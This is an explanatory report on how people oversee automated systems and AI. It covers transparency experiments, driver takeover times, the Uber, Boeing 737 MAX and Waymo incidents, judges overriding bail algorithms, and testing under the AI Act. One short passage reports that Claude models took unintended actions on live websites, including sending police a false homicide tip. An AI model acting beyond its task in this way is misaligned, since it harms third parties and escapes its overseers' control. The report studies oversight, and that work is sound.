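In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked students to choose between two plans that software had drawn up for a group of unmanned vehicles. The students performed best, and were best at telling good recommendations from bad ones, when they saw all three levels of information. This didn't slow them down. In a later replication with a slightly different screen, people again performed best with the most information but took longer to respond.

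A larger experiment shows where the improvement comes from. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each. For each mission, software recommended one of two vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle. The software was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the screen also showed how it had scored each vehicle:

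| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With the extra information, the students got about four more missions right out of 100, almost entirely because they accepted more good advice. They did not catch bad advice more often, which is disappointing because a supervisor's main job is to catch failures. Yet the evidence was on the screen. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the map showed the rain symbol but the software's chart did not.

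Telling people how confident the software was didn't help overall. Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations when the software was "somewhat" confident but only 64% when it was "highly" confident. It was sensible to rely more on confident advice, which was right 90% of the time, but this made students less likely to catch its mistakes.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that giving people extra information with automated advice stopped them from rejecting too much good advice from less reliable software, but didn't stop them from accepting bad advice from highly reliable software. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people given more information were no more accurate and checked the automation less.

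In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The extra information made them more accurate, but it didn't offset the harm done by the shorter deadline. The benefit may also depend on the operator, since *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that only people with better control of their attention became more accurate.

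In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants could choose whether to see the fuller display, but having the choice didn't make them more accurate. They asked for it on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Raising the stakes made no difference to how often they asked.

### When more information gets in the way

A single extra detail can undo the benefit of an explanation. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment in which software called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. When RoboLeader added a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", people accepted its advice less blindly and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), they did about as badly as people who got no reason. The age of a fog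 report is relevant but hard to interpret, because the fog might have cleared or thickened since.

Where the information appears also matters. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. According to the summary in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), operators responded faster to faults and noticed more of them when the screens showed automatic activity next to the pumps and valves concerned. But when a more autonomous system started up the whole plant and reported its actions on separate screens, operators noticed fewer deviations and did fewer checks, perhaps because they were watching the automation instead of the plant.

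Overload from added information seems to be uncommon. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found only two in which more information increased mental workload. In one, people spent longer looking at the display, and in the other they had more text to read.

### What the pooled results show

The reviews disagree about whether transparency helps on average. van de Merwe and colleagues saw an overall trend towards better performance, but they counted and compared findings instead of calculating an average effect. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) identified 46 eligible experiments and found "little evidence" that transparency is a generalisable principle. In one statistical analysis of ten comparable studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

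Tatasciore and colleagues found no gain in accuracy in their 2025 experiments, but when they pooled all their work on the vehicle task, they found higher accuracy, faster decisions, lower workload and higher trust. These results are compatible because the pooled analysis covers similar displays for one task, while Rajabiyazdi combined different displays and tasks. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet checked for publication bias, which could make the average effect look larger than it is. The results probably mean that a well-designed display can help with a particular task, and that a designer has to test each one.

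Few of these experiments resemble an emergency. Participants supervised automation and intervened when necessary in only five of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. In the others, they evaluated proposals or just watched. Only four studies used people with relevant expertise, and two of those counted ordinary drivers as experts.

### Taking over a car

Researchers use driving simulators to test how people take over from an automated system. The simulated car drives itself while the participant watches the road, reads or plays a game. Then an alarm sounds, for example because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

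Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were busy with something else, especially a handheld device, when they hadn't already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the alarm was only visual.

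Takeover times were also longer in less urgent situations, which makes the average takeover time hard to use. Experiments with short deadlines produce short times because a driver who will crash in five seconds can't take ten to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control at about 110 km/h with no emergency. They took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for those who had been reading.

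At 110 km/h, a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a five-second takeover uses about 153 metres. If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 67 metres to stop. In general, the distance is

$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $T$ is the takeover time and $a$ is the deceleration. The car must therefore detect the obstacle at least 220 metres away. For a driver who takes 26 seconds, it would have to give the alarm more than 800 metres away.

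In *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds and found that drivers with the shorter warning acted sooner but generally drove worse. Drivers can also have both hands on the wheel without being fully in control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A manufacturer that designs for an average takeover of 2.7 seconds would leave many drivers too little time.

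### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But people lose skills they don't use. The better the automation, the less practice the operator gets, and the cases that remain are likely to be unusual and difficult.

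Suppose someone drives 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that needs the driver to take control once every 1,000 kilometres. They do this 15 times a year and probably get quite good at it. If engineers improve the car so that the driver has to take control only once every 100,000 kilometres, that happens about once every seven years.

Operators also lose track of the situation. Bainbridge noted that workers in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system can't prepare this way. Even motivated people struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so watching closely all the time is hardly a solution.

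van de Merwe and colleagues describe a modern version of this argument, the "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

More reliable automation can reduce accidents even if it leaves operators less skilled at stepping in. Suppose a system fails ten times a year and its operator rescues it nine times, which leaves one accident. If a better system fails once a year and its operator, now out of practice, has an even chance of rescuing it, the expected number of accidents falls to half of one. But if the better system fails three times a year, the expected number rises to one and a half. In this example, the better system reduces accidents only if it cuts failures by more than a factor of five.

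### Alerts, practice and automatic safe states

With an alarm, the operator doesn't have to watch constantly. But an alarm works only for problems the system can detect, and Bainbridge pointed out that someone then has to notice when the alarm itself has failed. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

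Practice is the most direct remedy for lost skills. Operators can control the system by hand for a short time on each shift or rehearse emergencies in a simulator, although a simulator can't be programmed with faults that nobody has foreseen. Herrmann suggests that operators can also learn during ordinary work. For example, if a system warns that a pump is about to fail, an operator with a spare ready can leave the old pump running to see whether the warning was right. This teaches the operator how far to trust the system, but it is only sensible when a failure would do little harm. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might require the most spending on training, because operators rarely need to step in.

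A system can also vary how much it does by itself, so that people stay involved. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies comparing this adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Adaptive automation improved task performance by 0.35 standard deviations and measures of safety, such as how well people responded to failures, by 0.30, and it reduced workload by 0.50. The weakest and least consistent results came from systems that took over when the person performed badly, which some operators found stressful. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, so they provide little evidence about Bainbridge's main worry.

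The last option is for the system to reach a safe state without waiting for anyone. Suppose the car in the earlier example starts braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, as soon as the alarm sounds. During a five-second takeover it covers 128 metres instead of 153, and the driver can then stop it in another 30. The total stopping distance falls from 220 metres to 158. If the driver never responds, the car can keep braking until it stops, though a stopped car isn't always safe. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its automation needs a way to keep flying safely until someone takes over.

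### Supervising software agents

The supervisor of a software agent can usually gain time more easily than the supervisor of a vehicle, because most agents can pause without causing a collision. It is harder to tell whether a long series of actions contains a mistake. An agent may also finish the next 20 steps while its supervisor is still reading about the first.

One approach is to have the agent write a plan for a person to approve before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people. Agents carried out simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments, and users could be involved in the planning, the execution or both. The agents could work well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But users easily put too much trust in plans that only looked plausible. So a bank that asks an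 officer to approve its mortgage agent's plan each morning should not rely on that approval to catch a bad plan.

Operators can also review an agent's actions afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants found the usual step-by-step records cumbersome. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve the accuracy of their final judgments. Greater confidence could be harmful if it leads people to stop checking sooner.

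The grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues suggest how supervisors might use their time better. The 12 participants felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or using the AI's known weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, than about rechecking everything. They wanted to know what the AI was good and bad at, what their own job was, and what other overseers thought. The workshops didn't test whether these strategies catch more mistakes. A supervisor who checks only borderline grades would miss answers to which the AI confidently but wrongly gave full marks, so it would be sensible to check a random sample of the other answers too.

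## Records and investigations of systems in use

Few experiments last long enough for people to get bored with a system that usually works. An Uber test-car operator in Tempe, Arizona, had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode before the evening of 18 March 2018, when the car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The operator had to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

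| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The system treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately vehicle and unknown object | The car kept its speed of about 72 km/h |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The system still placed her outside the car's path |
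| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the system suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded, and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turned the wheel |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it couldn't predict her path.

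Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert during that second. When it ended, the system still didn't brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision altogether. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and could have stopped in about 21 metres with its brakes fully on. Brakes take a moment to act, so the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian, but at perhaps half the speed.

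Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. That is little time, since drivers in simulators need about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's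 poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber filmed them but rarely reviewed the footage, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

The operator couldn't see that the system kept changing its classification, because her tablet showed only the route and the car's movement. But the NTSB found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash, and a better display would not have helped her while she was watching her phone. She could have ended automated driving at once by touching the brake, turning the wheel or pressing a red knob. Manageability mattered more than explainability in this crash, because the car was controllable but Uber had no effective oversight and no reliable way for the car to protect people without it.

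An earlier alarm might have helped. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. To give the operator three seconds before the impact, the system would have had to sound an alarm while it still placed the woman outside the car's path. Alarms for every object the system was uncertain about would presumably have been frequent, and operators might have learned to ignore them.

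Explanation was more useful after the crash, when investigators used the log to trace the failure to particular design choices. Uber changed many of them. The revised system kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, and could brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. Uber also went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

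### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Although the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved conventional automation, not machine learning, they show that a system can be fully interpretable to its developers but not to its operators. Boeing's engineers could read the software's rules, but Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

The software, called MCAS, pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. On 29 October 2018, this happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. They kept countering it for several minutes before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

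Two cut-out switches would have disabled MCAS. A different crew had used them the day before, when the same plane had the same fault, and had landed safely. That crew didn't know about MCAS either, so pilots who recognised the symptoms and remembered the general procedure could stop it without an explanation. This was harder than Boeing had assumed, because the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once.

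After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to deal with the failure. In March 2019, the same failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the pilots used the cut-out switches, which also cut power to the electric motor that normally moved the tail. They then couldn't adjust the tail by hand, probably because the plane was flying too fast. The pilots apparently turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

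In the first crash, the lack of understanding probably mattered more, because the pilots had a control that would have worked and didn't use it. An off switch doesn't make a system manageable if using it leads to an unsafe state. In the second crash, the pilots knew what to switch off, but doing so left them without the power they needed to recover.

When US regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, they required changes to the software and pilot training. MCAS, the software that automatically pushes the nose down, now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

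### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

Waymo's driverless cars have nobody on board whose job is to take over. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to force it to slow down.

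On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

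The DMV could restrict the cars on freeways within a week without taking them off city streets, and it didn't need to know why they drove into closures. The people on the freeway had much less control, because an officer who has to swerve in front of a car to slow it down has no practical way to control it.

Understanding the cause matters more for getting the cars back on the freeway. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and its June recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, but the cars are off the freeway again, so its corrections evidently didn't solve the problem. According to Potter, the DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV isn't asking for an explanation, but Waymo will probably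 need to understand the failures to provide that proof.

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Fortune reported in November that the 82% figure came from Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. This is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers overall. The DMV could still be right about freeways, because the figures cover all driverless miles and mostly won't reflect the danger a car poses in a construction zone until it hits someone. Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

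The DMV has given no timeline for lifting the ban. At the end of November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

### Failures and rescues that leave no record

Investigations cover a selected sample of cases, because when a supervisor takes over in time there is usually no crash to investigate. Accident reports therefore probably make people look worse at intervening than they are. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB analysed one of those trips in detail. The operator responded promptly to an alert earlier in that trip, which we know only because the trip ended in a death and was investigated.

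Other failures go unnoticed. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of these actions. Anthropic took more than two months to discover and report the false tip, so being able to stop the model did not help in that case.

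Courts and public agencies can provide a more complete record, because they often log every recommendation and what the official did with it.

### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release each defendant before trial, and the law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

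An algorithm helped judges by adding up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, converting the points into two risk scores from 1 to 6, and recommending release or detention. The system was explainable because the judges saw the scores and the factors behind them and had been trained in how the scoring worked. It was also easy to overrule, since they could override the recommendation for any reason.

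The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. So they didn't just approve whatever the algorithm recommended, but these figures don't show whether they were right to disagree.

Comparing a judge's decisions with an algorithm's requires knowing what would have happened if the decisions had been different. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would also release 80, including ten whom the judge jailed. The court can see how the judge's 80 behaved, but not how those ten would have behaved if released, because they were in jail.

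Because of this gap in the data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero to 98%. It is 98% if every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and zero if every one of them would have missed court or been arrested again.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some judges released far more of them than others. The method has three steps:

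1. Take all the defendants below a given risk score, and compare each judge's release rate in this group with the rate of misconduct among those released.
2. Extend the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if the court released everyone below that score, as the algorithm would.
3. Repeat this for different scores, and compare each judge with the algorithm at the score where both release the same share of defendants.

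The last step matters because a judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, even without being any better at predicting it.

At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by overriding it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

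The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores. A court that only counted overrides couldn't tell the two groups apart, and a bank that used override rates to check on its credit officers would have the same problem.

The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

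Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show reliably who they are. The result also depends on bail judges having a single legal aim that researchers can measure. Officials who decide on sentences or benefits have to weigh several aims, so an override that looks like a mistake by one measure may be right by another.

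### Why officials follow or reject advice

A recommendation can also affect decisions for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks the recommendations may change how much judges risk by making certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone against an algorithm's advice may expect more blame if that person commits a crime.

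Public pressure seems to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova et al., 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

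Overrides are also supposed to protect people if a tool changes for the worse. *Risk Assessment as Policy* studied a tool for government detention decisions that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Although officers could disagree with the tool, changing it changed detention policy in practice.

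De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found more encouraging results at a US child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could notice that a score didn't fit without knowing how the tool had calculated it.

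In medicine, the records often lack a good comparison. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with an irregular heartbeat which found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from written treatment guidelines. Doctors may respond differently to software that comments on a particular patient.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without a language-model tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. The tool checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible errors, but left the decision to them. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. This is good evidence that clinicians made better decisions with the tool on average. It doesn't show how often they were right to ignore a warning, which would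 require a separate review of those cases.

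## How compliance is tested, and what firms report

Records of overrides rarely show whether the person was right to disagree with the system. An assessor can find out by planting known errors in the system's output and counting how many the overseers catch. That takes weeks, whereas checking that a bank has a stop button and a training record takes an afternoon. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of the AI Act's oversight rules to fall between these two approaches.

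### Checklists and trials

An auditor makes a checklist by turning each requirement of Article 14 into an item to tick. Langer and colleagues give three examples: someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, the overseer has had adequate training on what the system can and can't do, and there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and two auditors will probably reach the same result.

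But none of those checklist items shows whether the overseer catches mistakes. Langer and colleagues also doubt that a checklist could ever be complete, since auditors could keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A bank audited after the fact can always defend what it did as the best available option.

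In a trial, overseers monitor the system for a set period while assessors record whether the overseers notice faulty outputs, step in when needed, and override correctly. A trial can also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. Trials need people who know how to run experiments on human behaviour, and small firms may not be able to afford them. The results may not apply in another workplace, and they may go out of date when the supplier updates the model or experienced staff leave.

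Some requirements are hard to test because there is no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that can't all be met at once, so an assessor who wants to plant an unfair refusal as a test must first choose a definition. The assessor doesn't face this choice when planting a clear factual error, such as a monthly salary that the system has read as an annual one.

Langer and colleagues suggest running a trial when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This would save money, but a bank with perfect paperwork and inattentive overseers would never reach the trial stage. It seems better to require a trial for any system whose mistakes can do serious harm.

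### The available yardsticks

For explanations, the simplest yardstick is NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The last column of the table suggests how an assessor might apply each principle to the mortgage model:

| Principle | What NIST asks for | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs | Check that every refusal comes with a reason |
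| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanation | Ask applicants what they would have to change to get an offer |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output | Make the change that the letter suggests and run the model again |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | Submit an application unlike any in the training data, and see whether a person gets it |

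A clear letter with a false reason would pass the first two tests, so an assessor who stopped there would learn nothing about faithfulness.

Standard 7001-2021, from the engineering association IEEE, sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels call for documentation and training material. Higher levels require the system to explain why it just did something when a user asks and, at a higher level still, what it would do in another situation. A credit model could score well for credit officers and badly for investigators. The levels describe what kind of explanation people can get, so an assessor still has to check whether the explanation is true.

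ISO/IEC's explainability specification, TS 6254, describes ways developers can meet the objectives it sets for each audience. It is probably more useful for deciding what to test than for judging whether the result is good enough.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers both functional and non-functional testing of control. In software engineering, functional tests generally check whether a feature does what it should, and non-functional tests check how well it does it, for example how quickly or reliably. An assessor might first check that a stop command halts the mortgage agent, then measure how long that takes on the busiest day of the month.

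ISO and IEC also recommend that designers define the system's states so that they can be tested. A state should last long enough to be tested, qualified people should be able to observe it (for example in the logs), and there should be a defined way to put the system into it. If the agent's "paused" state left no trace in the log, an assessor would struggle to confirm that it had ever paused. The burden of a control includes its side effects as well as the time and resources it uses, so a stop that freezes every mortgage application for two days imposes a high burden even if it works.

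The most relevant draft for the AI Act's oversight rules is the European standard prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the edition from DIN, Germany's standards body. Its contents list includes reaction timeframes, testing for automation bias, and cases where people can't feasibly intervene in real time. There are separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. The contents list doesn't include time limits or pass marks.

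DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, so the requirements may still change. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a companion draft that covers transparency and isn't specific to any sector. If the EU adopts the final versions as harmonised standards, regulators will presume that a provider who follows them meets the corresponding parts of the Act. The final definition of "testing for automation bias" could therefore matter a lot, since it might require either a questionnaire or a trial with planted errors.

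In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends building a "forced error mode" into high-risk systems to test future users' judgment and check whether they trust the system too much.

### A worked assessment

Suppose an assessor wants to know how well credit officers oversee the mortgage model's refusals. (The figures below are invented, but the same design would work for a system that rejects job applicants.)

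The assessor takes 60 old applications that clearly deserved an offer and turns each one into a mistaken refusal. The bank mixes them with 2,940 ordinary refusals over four weeks. Only 2% of the files contain a planted error, so officers have little reason to expect one in the next file. The officers know the bank runs such tests, but not when. The bank blocks the letters for the planted files, so no real applicant is affected.

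| Planted error | Caught by officers |
|---|---|
| The system read a monthly salary as an annual one | 15 of 20 |
| The system counted the same debt twice | 7 of 20 |
| The data are right, but the assessor has lowered the model's score | 2 of 20 |
| Total | 24 of 60 |

The officers catch 40% of the errors. If they catch a share $p$ of $n$ planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

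which is 12 percentage points here, so the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 52%. The breakdown is more informative than the total. Officers usually notice a mistake that they can check against a payslip, but almost never notice a wrong score. More training might not help much with the scores, because nothing in the file looks wrong.

The assessor also has to count the correct refusals that officers reversed. Senior underwriters can do this by rechecking only the reversed files. Suppose they find officers wrongly reversed 29 of the ordinary refusals, or about 1%. In that case, the officers corrected 24 mistakes and made 29 new ones. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, these officers are useful only if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a loan the bank shouldn't have made.

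This trial would take less work than a laboratory experiment. If each planted file takes an hour to prepare and ten minutes to review, the 60 files take 70 hours, plus time for rechecking and analysis. The officers would have to review the other 2,940 files anyway.

A second test measures how quickly the bank can stop a model that has gone wrong. The assessor sets up a copy of the system that feeds the staff's usual screens, and introduces a fault that causes 30 wrongful refusals an hour:

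| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The fault begins | |
| 13:30 | An analyst notices that refusals have risen | 270 |
| 15:12 | A manager with the authority to stop the model does so | 102 |
| 15:40 | The last letter leaves the supplier's system | 28 |

In the 400 minutes between the fault and the last letter, 200 people would have received a wrongful refusal. A stop button that worked instantly would have spared only 14 of them. Letting the analyst press it without waiting for a manager would have spared 51. The bank could have spared all 200 by holding each day's letters until the evening and then removing the faulty ones from the queue.

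The stop also needs testing many times, including under heavy load and with a broken connection. If it works in 20 out of 20 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, which software can run overnight.

Some of those stops should come in the middle of a task. ISO and IEC call an operation "atomic" if the system is guaranteed either to perform it or not to perform it. If a stop leaves an application marked as refused but no letter goes out, the refusal wasn't atomic. The system is not in a safe state, because the applicant will never get an answer.

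Finally, the assessor tests the explanations. The bank picks 200 letters that say a lower debt would have led to an offer, and the assessor runs the model on each application with that lower debt. If the model still rejects 30 of the applications, 15% of the letters are false. This test needs no overseers and would probably take less than a day.

### Passing the checklist and failing the trial

The same bank could pass all three of Langer and colleagues' sample items:

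| Checklist item | The bank's evidence | Result of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Officers know about automation bias | Signed training records | They missed 36 of 60 planted errors |
| Officers have had training on the system's limitations | Certificates from an online course | They caught 2 of 20 wrong scores |
| There is a stop button | A button on the manager's screen | Wrongful letters went out for 6 hours and 40 minutes |

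The bank isn't lying about any of this. It could even argue that it complies with the law, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it.

The trial doesn't show whether 40% is enough. One way to decide is to compare the officers with a cheaper safeguard. Software that checks each income against the payslip might catch all 20 salary errors and free the officers for other work. Benchmarking against a second model might work better for the wrong scores.

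Trials can also be too easy. If the bank had chosen the errors itself and planted only misread salaries, its officers would have scored 75%. The assessor should therefore choose the errors and change them between trials so that officers don't learn to recognise the planted files. Even then, a trial tests only for the kinds of error the assessor thought to plant.

### What firms report

Surveys of financial firms suggest that many don't fully understand the AI they use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters of them used AI, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Financial Institutions News reports that 46% of respondents had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. Firms understood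 other companies' models less well than their own, a problem that Linklaters' *AI in financial services survey results shine light on third party risks* links to firms' growing reliance on suppliers.

These are firms' assessments of their own understanding. A firm that claims to understand its models completely may have studied them closely, or may not have looked hard enough to find what it doesn't understand.

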